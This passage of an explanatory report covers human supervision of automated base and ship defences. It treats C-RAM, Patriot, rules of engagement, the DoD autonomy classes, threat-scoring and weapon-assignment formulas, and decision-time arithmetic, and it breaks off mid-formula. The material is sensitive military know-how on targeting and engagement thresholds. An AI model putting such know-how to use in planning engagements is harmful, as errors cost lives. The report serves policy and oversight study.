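# Human supervision of automated defences around protected positions, and the role of rules of engagement

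## What these defences do and what it means to supervise them

Automated defences are weapon systems that detect objects heading for a base, a ship or another defended position, sort the dangerous ones from the rest, and then recommend fire or open fire themselves. Armed forces buy them because rockets, missiles and drones can arrive faster than a crew could find, aim at and hit them by hand. A soldier supervising the system may have to approve every shot, or may watch it work and stop it when it goes wrong. In both cases the soldier acts under rules of engagement (ROE), the commanders' orders on when, where, against whom and on whose authority troops may use force. US Navy ships have carried such weapons for decades. The US Army adopted one of the Navy's guns in 2005 and put it on bases in Iraq.

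### One attack, from radar return to shot

In 2007 Staff Sergeant Alberto Marcillo was asleep in his tent on one of those bases after guard duty when incoming munitions woke him. He remembered explosions coming closer, then a gun starting up, then alarms, then explosions in the air instead of on the ground (Kenney 2012, *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*). The gun was part of C-RAM (Counter Rocket, Artillery, Mortar), the Army's combination of radars, alarms and guns against short-range fire.

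Marcillo saw none of what went on at the controls. The Army's accounts of how it trained C-RAM crews fill that in, chiefly Kenney's and an earlier one by Brabenec (2009), in *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors*. Put together, they give roughly this order:

1. A radar picks up a round in flight, and the system opens a track, its running record of one object's position, speed, height and presumed identity. A soldier in an operations cell watches the airspace on a monitor.
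2. The system predicts where the round will come down. The gun fires only at rockets and mortar rounds in the threat zone, so a round heading for empty ground outside it needs no decision from anyone.
3. An operator certifies the object as a target, and the cell gives or withholds approval to fire. (Kenney has the certifying and Brabenec the approval; they may be describing a single act.)
4. Loudspeakers call "incoming" three times, which leaves people on the base a few seconds to take cover.
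5. The operator of the gun, in 2009 usually a sailor on loan, takes a last look to make sure that the object is not a coalition aircraft.
6. The gun's radar locks on and the gun fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds, which burst at a certain altitude so that fewer of them injure people below.

A person can therefore prevent the shot at step 3 or step 5. Other people have already influenced the shot before the radar detects anything, by drawing the zone, limiting the directions in which the gun may point and switching the system on. This is the procedure instructors taught, and a crew under fire may have done something else. Marcillo remembers the gun firing before the alarm, the reverse of the sequence Kenney describes, but he had just woken up, so his memory is weak evidence on that point.

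Missile defences divide the human role differently. On 23 June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, which US and Qatari crews defended with Patriot missiles. CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025), the defender's own first account, announced the same day that the batteries had defeated the attack without casualties. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later described how the American crews worked. A sergeant and four soldiers outside the vehicles turn a key to give a lieutenant inside control of the missiles. The lieutenant then has about 120 seconds "to either succeed or fail". Turning the key is clearly a human decision, made before the first missile is in view. In the two minutes that follow, the lieutenant could be approving each launch or watching the battery launch by itself,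 which are quite different jobs.

### The main families

Guns against rockets and mortars, like the one in Iraq, protect an area from rounds that are already falling. They were developed from ship guns such as Phalanx, which serve as a last layer of defence against low-flying cruise missiles. Sailors also use these ship guns against boats and aircraft. Raytheon, which makes both the land and ship versions, gives the rate of fire as 3,000 or 4,500 shots a minute and advertises "autonomous target detection and engagement".

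Missile systems have a longer range. Patriot travels on trucks, and the crew in its single control station can run up to eight launchers. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Israel's Iron Dome launches small interceptors at rockets that its computers calculate will hit populated areas. Vehicle protection systems defend a single tank or armoured carrier by destroying an anti-tank rocket in the last fraction of a second of its flight.

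Counter-drone systems are the youngest and most mixed family, often with jammers, guns and small interceptors on the same base. The Army has credited one interceptor, the Coyote, with 170 kills and deployed it at 36 sites outside the United States, according to The War Zone's *Army Coyote Drone Hunting Drones Have Scored 170 Combat Kills*. The Modern War Institute's *Understanding the Counterdrone Fight*, an account of the fighting around bases in Iraq and Syria, views such missiles favourably but notes that some cost over $100,000, about ten times as much as the drone they destroy. Early versions were also slow to spin up before launch, which left a person less time to decide.

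Weapons can move from one family of defences to another. A C-RAM crew bound for Al Asad in western Iraq trained at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, mainly to counter rockets. Its instructors explained what to do about a drone, then added "but it won't happen", one soldier told CENTCOM. The crew practised against a small drone anyway, at Fort Sill and again in Iraq.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe a person's role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of detecting, deciding and firing. The Pentagon uses different terms, which it set out in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A July 2026 Just Security commentary, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, matches the first two rows below to those terms but calls the match rough.

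| Loop term | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Nearest Pentagon class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves before the system can engage | No shot | Semi-autonomous |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop the system | The system fires | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Human out of the loop | Activates the system and cannot stop it in time | The system fires | Autonomous, without supervision |

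Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system that lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon itself has failed. A stop button that works only after the gun has hit a friendly helicopter would not meet this definition.

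A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The system may automatically find, track and identify objects, rank them by priority, and even time the shot. The Department of Defense counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific group, but not a general class or type of target. On a natural reading, an officer who approves fire at the six rockets now on the screen has selected a group. If the officer instead tells the system to shoot at any rocket that comes over the wall, the officer has named a class, and the system is selecting its own targets.

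The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. Some officers have said that it does, including a colonel who worked on requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office in 2021 and believed that a person had to authorise every engagement. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the colonel "is simply wrong". Allen was writing in 2022 about the original 2012 directive, but the 2023 version has no such rule either. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US diplomats have explained that the phrase is deliberately open because the right level depends on the setting.

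The loop terms also shift in meaning. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets, which is separate from air defence. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the new text as describing a human in the loop as a person who "initiates actions", in contrast to systems in which AI initiates and people monitor. On a base under rocket fire, the process starts when the enemy fires and the radar detects the rocket. If a human had to start the process to be in the loop, hardly any crew in this field would qualify, even those that approve every shot. For base defence, the useful test is whether the system can fire before someone has agreed.

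A weapon's class can change from night to night, because it depends on the mode the crew has selected and the orders they are under. Raytheon slides from 2007 offered the land-based Phalanx gun for "man-in-the-loop, autonomous or integrated" operation. Just Security gives a similar example from outside air defence, the Altius attack drone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target. For approval purposes, the Pentagon treats a weapon with both autonomous and human-in-the-loop modes as autonomous, however cautiously the crew means to use it.

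These definitions may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported on 27 September 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet published a new text.

### Rules of engagement and the two errors

The mode sets what the machine can do, but the people in charge of it may allow only what the rules of engagement permit. The rules permit force in response to an attack (a hostile act) or the threat of an imminent one (hostile intent). They also set how certain a crew must be about an object before firing, and who may give the order. Under the directive, anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must follow the applicable rules, the law of war and the weapon's safety rules. This duty rests on the person even when the machine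 picks the target, so someone has to turn orders written for people into zones, modes and thresholds.

Those settings can lead to two kinds of error. A wrongful engagement is fire at a friendly, civilian or otherwise protected object. A missed attack is a hostile object that gets through because the defenders did not detect, recognise or stop it. A commander who makes one of these errors rarer usually makes the other more common if the sensors and the time available stay the same.

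The reason is overlap. Some hostile drones look like friendly ones on radar, and a friendly aircraft with a broken radio can behave like an attacker. Suppose that the evidence on a track comes down to one number, *p*, the probability that the object is hostile. Somebody has to choose the value of *p* at which the defence fires. A higher value spares more of the friendly aircraft that look suspicious and lets through more of the attackers that look innocent, and a lower one does the opposite. If *W* is the harm of hitting a protected object and *M* the harm of letting an attacker through, fire does less expected harm than waiting when

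*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

To use invented figures, if an object might be either an airliner with 200 people aboard or a drone that would kill four, the crew should be more than 98 per cent sure it is a drone before firing (200/204). If the worst mistake is a burst of fire at a bird, almost any suspicion is enough. The model leaves out a good deal, including falling debris and interceptors that miss or run short, but it shows why a single threshold for everything in the sky would be a bad rule.

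Better sensors can reduce both errors because they shrink the overlap. Waiting can too, since a track usually becomes clearer as it comes nearer, but a crew that waits too long misses the attack. The commander's choice of loop arrangement matters most at this point, because it determines which error a slow human is likely to cause. If a person in the loop is late, distracted or cut off, nothing fires, and the likely error is a missed attack. With a person on the loop, the system fires unless that person stops it in time, so the likely error when they are late is a wrongful engagement.

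The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for many wrongful engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. It has no matching term for missed attacks, although its broad definition of failure, a system's inability to perform as intended, covers many of them. It defines reducing failures as bringing unintended engagements down to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, so a weapon that never fires does not qualify.

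Task & Purpose reported on a brigade of the Army's 10th Mountain Division that defended coalition bases in Iraq and Syria on a deployment that began in 2023. During that period, troops in the region faced 170 attacks by drones, rockets, mortars and ballistic missiles. The brigade's soldiers shot down close to 100 drones, but others got through. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because one attack can involve several drones or none.

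### Why a fixed place differs from a search for people

Public debate about autonomous weapons is mostly about machines that search for people to attack. Just Security recounts the most cited case, a 2021 United Nations report on Kargu-2 attack drones in Libya. The drones may have hunted convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, though the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously. To do this lawfully, a machine would have to distinguish fighters from civilians, and fighters still in the battle from those who are wounded or surrendering.

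A mortar round raises none of those questions. It cannot surrender, it has no civilian counterpart, and its trajectory shows where it will land. The defence also stays in one place, so the crew can learn which flights pass over the base and when. An engagement is over in seconds or minutes. By contrast, according to CSIS, the Israeli Harpy drone can circle a region for up to nine hours waiting for an enemy radar to switch on, and much can change on the ground in that time.

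Governments have treated the two cases differently for these reasons. Dozens of militaries already use missile defences with autonomous functions, and Allen describes these systems as broadly accepted. The Pentagon exempts operator-supervised weapons from its senior review if they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack and select only equipment ("materiel"), not people, as targets.

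But materiel, such as a helicopter or an airliner, can have people inside it. Raytheon's 2007 slides list the things on which the company had tried Phalanx, some of them apparently only to track. The list includes jets, helicopters, small boats and a swimmer, as well as mortar rounds and cruise missiles. The case for letting a machine fire first is therefore strongest for objects that fall like shells and weaker for anything that flies like an aircraft, as most attack drones do.

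## From sensor data to a ranked list of threats

A radar can usually recognise a mortar round from its path alone. Anything that flies like an aircraft is harder to identify, because a drone, a returning helicopter and an off-course airliner can all first appear as a faint echo. Navies call the steps from first echo to shot the detect-to-engage sequence. Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, written for Australia's defence research organisation, divides these steps among three officers on a warship. One compiles the picture of what is around the ship, another judges the threats and approves a response, and a third fires and checks the result. Crews on land divide the jobs differently but follow much the same steps.

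| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Typical error | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Echoes, heat, light, sound, radio signals | A detection at one place and time | Alert on a bird, or none on a small drone | Fixed signal thresholds for radar; machine learning for images, sound and radio |
| Track | Successive detections | Position, speed, height, course | Two objects joined, or one split in two | Fixed formulas |
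| Fuse | Tracks from several sensors | One track per object | Duplicates; one sensor's fault spreads | Fixed formulas, some machine learning |
| Classify | Signal shape, size, movement | A type, such as bird, drone or jet | Unfamiliar object put in a familiar class | Increasingly machine learning |
| Identify | IFF reply, flight plan, route, behaviour | Friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown | Friend with a faulty radio labelled hostile | Fixed rules and a person's decision |
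| Rank | Tracks, identities, defended positions | An ordered list of threats | Harmless aircraft near the top | Fixed rules or a scoring formula |
| Match weapons | The list and the weapons available | A proposed weapon for each track | Interceptors wasted on the wrong track | A simple rule or an optimisation program |

Errors at one step carry over into later steps. If someone labels a friendly helicopter hostile, the ranking formula will put it near the top of the list and the assignment program will select a suitable missile to shoot it down, even if both work perfectly.

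### Finding an object and keeping hold of it

Long-range search radars are less precise than short-range ones. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) gives typical figures. A long-range set reaches beyond 200 kilometres, updates about every ten seconds and has a bearing error of between half a degree and two degrees. An error of one degree misplaces an aircraft at 200 kilometres by about 3.5 kilometres, and an airliner flies about 2.5 kilometres between updates. A short-range set updates at least once a second and has a bearing error of a tenth of a degree, which is less than 100 metres at 50 kilometres.

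Small drones are hard to tell from birds on radar because they return about as much energy, as *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) notes. A radar sensitive enough to detect every drone will also detect many birds. A drone's spinning propellers add small shifts to the frequency of the echo, a pattern called micro-Doppler, which software can use to help separate drones from birds.

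Other sensors fill some of the gaps. Thermal cameras work at night and short-wave infrared cameras work by day and night, according to *Drone Detection with Event Cameras* (2025). Microphones can pick up a drone's sound, and radio receivers can pick up the link between a drone and its pilot. Researchers who favour one sensor tend to be the most critical of the others. *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which works with radio signals, points out that bad weather and motion blur impair cameras, and that microphones need quiet surroundings and short distances. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) points out that radio detection works less well when a drone flies without a link to its pilot.

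A single detection gives little information about where an object is going. Tracking software predicts where the object should be at the next update, looks for a detection near that point, and corrects its estimate of speed and course. When two objects cross, the software can swap their tracks. When it misses several updates, it may drop the track and open a new one, which may lack the "friendly" label that someone gave the old one. Roux and van Vuuren add that ground reflections, unusual atmospheric conditions and jamming all degrade the data, and that a formation can appear as a single aircraft if the sensors cannot separate its members.

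Fusion combines tracks from several sensors into one. The basic reason for doing this, given in *Distributed Multisensor ISAC* (2025), is that a transmitting drone is easiest to find by its radio link, while radar can still detect one that isn't transmitting. The survey *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (2025) attributes the high false-alarm rates of early counter-drone systems partly to their reliance on one sensor. The radar-and-sound study reports that the two sensors together performed better in outdoor trials than either did alone.

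The gain from combining sensors depends on their making different errors. A gull that looks like a quadcopter on radar is unlikely to sound like one, so a microphone that also detects a quadcopter adds evidence that one is there. Two radars of the same type may well misidentify the same gull. Software that treats their reports as independent will count one piece of evidence twice and report more certainty than it should.

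### Classifying the object

Classification gives the track a type. Simple rules can do part of this. For example, a rule can exclude birds if the object is flying at 250 metres a second. For finer distinctions, engineers now mostly use machine learning. They give the software thousands of labelled recordings, and it adjusts itself until it can reproduce the labels. Engineers therefore don't have to describe what a drone sounds like, but nobody knows for certain which features of the recordings the software relies on.

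Performance falls in new surroundings mainly because the software uses whatever separates the classes in the training data, which may include the hum of a particular microphone or the trees behind a particular airfield. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) shows how researchers can miss the problem. Public collections of drone radio signals usually hold a few long recordings, cut into many short pieces. If a researcher sorts the pieces at random into training and test sets, pieces of the same recording land in both, and the software can score well by recognising the recording. Testing on whole recordings kept out of training avoids this. The paper warns that a buyer who relies on a contaminated score of 99 per cent could get a detector that performs close to chance in a new environment.

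Even a small change from training conditions can make software that detects or identifies drones less accurate. *CrossRF* (2025) tested the identification of drones by their radio signals on frequency channels not used in training. Without a method to adapt the software, accuracy was about 26 to 27 per cent. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) compared recordings from different microphones and found that small drones recorded on one of them formed a separate cluster in the software's internal representation. The paper expects this difference to do little harm to drone detection in its setting, but it reports a larger shift in the background noise.

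Thermal cameras provide the clearest numbers. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested detectors on several collections of footage. On one collection, 3 per cent of alerts were false when the detector had trained on footage from that collection, and 76 per cent when it had trained on other footage. In some tests the detectors missed more than half the drones. They also consistently mistook aircraft for drones, even on footage from collections they had trained on, which is an especially serious error at a base with its own runway. Some of the test footage was labelled incorrectly, so the detectors were not responsible for all the measured errors.

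Classifiers fail differently on objects that were absent from their training. A classifier with three classes, such as bird, drone and jet, has to divide its certainty among those three, so it will label a weather balloon as one of them and may do so with high confidence. *Cognitive Fusion* describes this problem for drone signals, where software built only for known signals assigns unknown ones to a known type. Researchers are working on classifiers that can return "none of these", but that result is useful to a defence only if somebody has decided what the crew should do with an unknown object.

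### Identifying whose it is

Classifying an object correctly does not establish whether it is hostile, because friendly forces also fly drones, sometimes the same models as the enemy. Hammond describes this step, identification, as typically a manual decision, even on ships that automate most of the other steps.

The main electronic tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, an article by Grigoraș and Mușat from Romania's Land Forces Academy, calls electronic identification the most trusted method. It is reasonable to trust a valid reply, because an enemy would find one hard to produce, but much less reasonable to treat silence as proof that an aircraft is hostile. Hostile aircraft don't answer, but neither do birds, many small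 friendly drones, civilian aircraft without military codes, or a friendly jet whose equipment has failed. The defenders' own equipment can also fail, as it did aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg.

Procedural identification relies on where an aircraft is and what it should be doing there. Controllers publish corridors, altitudes and entry points, and software checks each track against them and against filed flight plans. Roux and van Vuuren propose two kinds of automatic flag. An absolute flag goes up when an aircraft crosses a fixed limit, for example by leaving a safety lane or entering a restricted zone without permission. A relative flag goes up when an aircraft departs from its own earlier behaviour, for example by flying at a speed several standard deviations from its average so far. The flags draw the operator's attention to particular aircraft but do not rank them by how dangerous they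 are.

Behaviour is weaker evidence of a threat than it first appears. In the rules that Roux and van Vuuren list for a conventional war, either a wrong IFF response or a trail of smoke can put an aircraft in the "unknown or hostile" class. A damaged friendly aircraft returning with a broken radio would meet both conditions. A single missile hit can cause both, so they may not be separate signs of an enemy.

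### What an alert is worth

The chance that an alert is correct depends on the proportion of tracks that are hostile, called the base rate. Suppose a classifier catches 99 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The table shows the results for 10,000 tracks in a quiet period and 10,000 in a raid. The figures are invented, and fractions are long-run averages.

| | Quiet period | Raid |
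|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 10 | 5,000 |
| Hostile tracks flagged | 9.9 | 4,950 |
| Other tracks flagged | 99.9 | 50 |
| Alerts that are real | about 9% | 99% |
| Hostile tracks missed | 0.1 | 50 |

The classifier is exactly as good in both columns. In the quiet period it has 9,990 chances to make a mistake about something harmless, and 1 per cent of 9,990 is ten times the number of real attackers. In general, if *h* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of other tracks that it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are real is

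*r* × *h* / (*r* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*)).

In the earlier choice between an airliner and a small drone, the crew needed to be more than 98 per cent sure before firing. An average alert from this classifier would just meet that threshold during the raid but fall far short of it in the quiet period. To reach 98 per cent in the quiet period with the same detection rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 2 harmless tracks in 100,000.

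One fixed alarm threshold therefore cannot suit both nights. A threshold strict enough for peacetime will miss more attackers in a raid, and one loose enough for a raid will give a peacetime crew too many false alerts. People who receive ten false alerts for every real one tend to stop taking them seriously. The crew can adjust the threshold to the situation, but lowering it when a raid starts raises the chance of a false flag for every friendly aircraft still in the air. With a fixed threshold, a friendly helicopter has the same 1 per cent chance of a false flag on either night.

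The false-alarm rate can also change when the system moves, even if nobody adjusts the settings. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) tests for this by setting thresholds that gave false alarms on 1 and 5 per cent of familiar background sounds, then measuring false alarms at the same thresholds on road traffic and other unfamiliar noise. If a base's false-alarm rate turned out to be 5 per cent instead of 1, the share of alerts in the quiet period that were real would drop from 9 per cent to about 2.

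A confidence figure on a screen has the same weakness. Suppose that engineers trained the classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks, and that it displays "99%" for a certain kind of echo. That figure may be accurate when half of all tracks are hostile. On a quiet night, when only one track in a thousand is hostile, the same kind of echo has about a 9 per cent chance of being hostile. The display could correct for this using an estimate of the base rate, but that estimate would come from intelligence and judgement and could be wrong by a factor of ten. A tired operator could also easily misread "99% drone", which describes the type of object, as a 99 per cent chance that the object is hostile.

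The same arithmetic applies to aircraft that do not answer an IFF interrogation. Suppose 95 per cent of friendly aircraft answer correctly and hostile ones never do. If there are 99 friendly aircraft for every hostile one, about 17 per cent of the silent tracks are hostile. If there are equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft, the share rises to about 95 per cent.

### Scoring the threats

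Threat evaluation ranks the tracks. Hammond groups the usual inputs under proximity, capability (what the object could do to the defended position) and intent. Sensors can measure proximity well and capability tolerably. Intent is largely a matter of judgement, based on evidence such as the IFF response, recent manoeuvres, whether a fire-control radar is switched on, and the political climate, which serves as a base rate.

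Most proximity scores start from the closest point of approach, the point on an object's present course where it will pass nearest to the defended position. Let *r* now stand for the object's position measured from the defended position, and *v* for its velocity relative to it, both as vectors. The time to reach the closest point is

*t* = −(*r* · *v*) / |*v*|²

and the distance at which the object will pass is

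*d* = |*r* + *v* × *t*|.

If *t* is negative, the object is already moving away. Hammond adds *d* / |*v*|, the time the object would need to fly straight in if it turned at the closest point, and calls the total the time before hit.

To get a score between 0 and 1, choose a time *T* and a distance *D* beyond which nothing counts, and take

score = (1 − *t*/*T*) × (1 − *d*/*D*),

with zero for anything outside those limits or moving away. Let *T* be 300 seconds and *D* 10 kilometres. A drone 12 kilometres out, flying straight at the base at 50 metres a second, will arrive in 240 seconds and scores 0.20. An airliner 30 kilometres out, flying at 250 metres a second on a course that passes 3 kilometres from the base, will reach its closest point in about 119 seconds. It scores 0.42. The airliner ranks first.

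The formula correctly reflects that the airliner will be close sooner, but it doesn't account for who is flying. Multiplying each score by the probability that the object is hostile corrects the order in this example. If that probability is one in a thousand for the airliner and one in two for the drone, the scores become 0.0004 and 0.10. The ranking then depends heavily on identification, the step with the weakest evidence.

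Roux and van Vuuren suggest several scores of this kind, based on time, heading or passing distance. One allows for a turn by calculating the shortest time the aircraft would need to reach the position if it turned as hard as it could. When there are several positions to defend, they weight each one by its importance, with the weights summing to 1, and add up the weighted scores. Whoever sets the weights has a lot of influence over the result, because an aircraft heading straight for a barracks with a weight of 0.1 may score barely 0.1 overall, even if its course is certain.

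Hammond reports that many combat systems instead use if-then rules, such as assigning a certain threat level to an aircraft of a certain type if it gives no IFF reply. Rules are fast, and an investigator can read them afterwards, but they handle doubt badly because each question needs a yes or a no. A probabilistic model can represent uncertainty. In one of Hammond's examples, a target has a 90 per cent chance of being capable of an attack and, if it is capable, a 70 per cent chance of having hostile intent. After adding smaller contributions from less clear-cut cases, the model gives a 66.1 per cent probability that the target is a threat. The inputs are illustrative, so the result is less precise than the decimal place suggests, and in a real control room somebody would have to justify the 70 per cent estimate.

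Hammond prefers a third method, the evidential network, because it can represent ignorance. If an officer is 90 per cent confident that an aircraft with its fire-control radar on will release a weapon, an ordinary probability model assigns the other 10 per cent to "no weapon". The evidential network leaves it unassigned, which is more accurate if the officer doesn't know. However, the mathematics is much harder, and Hammond's version was a prototype. Roux and van Vuuren propose running simple and complex models side by side and letting the operator override them or switch some of them off. Their most advanced model needs good intelligence on the enemy's weapons and habits, which they admit is very hard to get.

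### Matching weapons to tracks

Next the system proposes which weapon should engage which track. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem, and in a defence the aim is to minimise the expected damage from attackers that get through. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, sets out the standard form. With slightly different letters, it is:

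minimise Σᵢ *a*ᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − *k*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *D*ⱼ for each weapon type *j*.

Here *a*ᵢ is the damage that attacker *i* would do, *k*ᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type *j* stops it, *x*ᵢⱼ is the number of such weapons fired at it (an integer), and *D*ⱼ is the number in stock. The product is the chance that every shot at that attacker misses.

For example, a defence might have three identical interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, against a missile that would do 10 units of damage and a drone that would do 4. The first interceptor would prevent an expected 7 units of damage if fired at the missile and 2.8 if fired at the drone, so it goes to the missile. A second shot at the missile would prevent only another 2.1, so the second interceptor goes to the drone. The third goes to the missile, because a second shot at the drone would prevent only 0.84. The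 expected damage is then 2.1 units. Firing all three at the missile would have left 4.27 units, 4 of them from the drone.

This one-at-a-time procedure is called maximum marginal return. It finds the best answer in the example, but it doesn't always do so with several types of weapon. The number of possible assignments grows quickly, reaching about 7 × 10¹⁹ with 15 different interceptors and 20 attackers if each interceptor can go to one attacker or stay unused. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, note that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. Their algorithm spreads the marginal-return idea over separate units that exchange bids, so it needs no central computer. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* stated in 2007 that no existing exact method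 could solve even a case with 20 weapons and 20 targets. Researchers have since published faster exact methods, but a quick, nearly optimal answer is often more useful to a crew than a perfect one that arrives late.

Older systems mostly engage the closest threat first, without optimising. Starý, Marek and Bilinová (2026), in *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence*, compared that rule with a formula that weighs the chance of interception, the time available and the cost. They simulated raids of 20 attackers against 15 interceptors and guns, 150 times for each setting of the weights. With balanced weights, the formula raised expected kills per raid from 5.91 to 6.54, about 11 per cent, at almost the same total cost, but more than 13 of the 20 attackers still got through.

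That improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a small drone and a ballistic missile each count as one kill. The model makes dangerous targets harder to hit, so a formula that rewards likely hits will tend to favour easy targets. The average time to spare also more than doubled, which would fit a shift towards slow drones. Starý and colleagues used generic figures and say they checked the program's logic but not whether its results match real firings.

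A supervisor should know that the standard formula assumes that shots are independent and that everything on the list is an attacker. In practice, one error in the track can make every interceptor miss. Norkin, and Mammadov and colleagues, allow for the cost of a weapon, but the basic objective has no term for the harm of hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft. If such an aircraft is listed by mistake, a better optimiser will make the defence more efficient at shooting it down.

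Norkin also considers a minimum standard for particular attackers, in addition to the average. To keep the missile's chance of getting through below 5 per cent, the crew in the example would need three interceptors, since two leave a 9 per cent chance and three leave 2.7 per cent. If there is time to check the result after each shot, firing them one at a time would give the same protection and use about 1.4 interceptors on average.

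### What AI does in systems now in service

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Saying "AI"* that software for military decisions used to consist of hand-built decision trees, and that developers have been moving towards machine learning. They want people to name the particular system and task. This is sensible, because "AI-enabled" air defence could mean a camera that recognises propellers, a program that ranks tracks, or one that fires. Phalanx had its autonomous mode long before the present interest in machine learning.

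There is little public information on counter-drone command systems. Grigoraș and Mușat wrote in 2025 that even the US Army's Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control, which they rank among the most advanced, relied on manual steps to counter drones. They argue that automation would be faster and "completely free of human error", but offer no measurements. The second claim is wrong because people would still write the software, choose its training data and set its thresholds.

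In August 2025, Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* reported that Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, wanted future systems to distinguish threats accurately, positively identify them and choose the interceptor automatically. The article also covers MADIS, a Marine Corps vehicle system that combines radar, cameras, jamming, guns and missiles, and that Marines had recently begun using in training. It says that MADIS tracks threats much faster than a person can and that Anduril won a $200 million contract to give it more autonomy. The contract shows that the Marine Corps wants this capability, but the article gives no detection or false-alarm rates to show how well it works.

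Most of the test results are for single components, such as the thermal detectors, or for simulated raids. They are useful warnings, but nobody can combine them into an error rate for a whole system at a particular base. Some of the missing data is probably secret. Wood and colleagues say that secrecy forced them to guess at parts of their survey, and complain that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, a maker of military data software, without checking it. Secrecy may not be the only reason data is missing, though. *Evaluating the Performance of TEWA Systems*, a thesis on threat evaluation and weapon allocation, observes that armed forces already use many such systems and that it is unclear how to measure their performance.

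People who want more automation also disagree about where it should stop. Gainey's list of tasks to automate includes positive identification. Grigoraș and Mușat would automate weapon choice and engagement but leave a person the authority to identify a track. The base-rate arithmetic supports them, since the person may know things that the sensors can't measure, such as that a patrol is due back.

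## Working out the time available and choosing who decides

Someone who knows that a patrol is due back can prevent a mistaken shot at it only if there is time to notice its track and act. That time depends mostly on distances and speeds, so before an attack a commander can estimate it and choose who or what will decide whether to fire.

### The seconds left for a person

Decision time is what remains of an attacker's approach after subtracting the time the equipment needs:

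decision time = (detection range − last safe intercept range) ÷ speed − time to confirm the track − interceptor flight time.

The last safe intercept range is the shortest distance at which a hit still protects the position. If the defence destroys a drone closer than that, the warhead or wreckage may land on the people there.

In this example, the radar detects a drone at 5 kilometres, and the defence must hit it before it comes within 1 kilometre. The system needs 10 seconds to confirm the track, and the interceptor flies for 5 seconds. These figures and the results in the table do not describe any real system.

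| | Drone at 50 m/s | Drone at 150 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fly from 5 km to 1 km | 80 s | 26.7 s |
| Decision time | 65 s | 11.7 s |
| Decision time if the crew keeps 10 s for a second shot | 55 s | 1.7 s |
| Time per drone if 20 arrive together and one person takes them in turn | 3.3 s | 0.6 s |

Tripling the speed cuts the decision time by more than four-fifths, because confirmation and interceptor flight still take 15 seconds. At about 267 metres a second, no time is left to decide. Late detection has the same effect. Even a slow drone leaves no time for a decision if it first appears on radar at 1.75 kilometres.

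The formula also shows how much time a better sensor or faster software would add. Another kilometre of detection range gives the crew 20 more seconds against the slow drone but fewer than 7 against the fast one. Halving the confirmation time adds 5 seconds against both, which makes little difference against the slow drone but increases the crew's time against the fast one by more than 40 per cent.

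The last row of the table is optimistic because it assumes that the system confirms all 20 tracks by itself and all at once. A person confirming tracks at 10 seconds each would get through only seven slow drones before the last moment to launch, with almost no time left to decide anything. A second operator would double these figures, provided the two did not lose time working out who was handling which drone.

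### Mortar rounds, rockets and sea-skimming missiles

The flight time of a mortar round depends on how far and how steeply it flies. Ignoring air resistance, it is

√(2 × *R* × tan *θ* / *g*),

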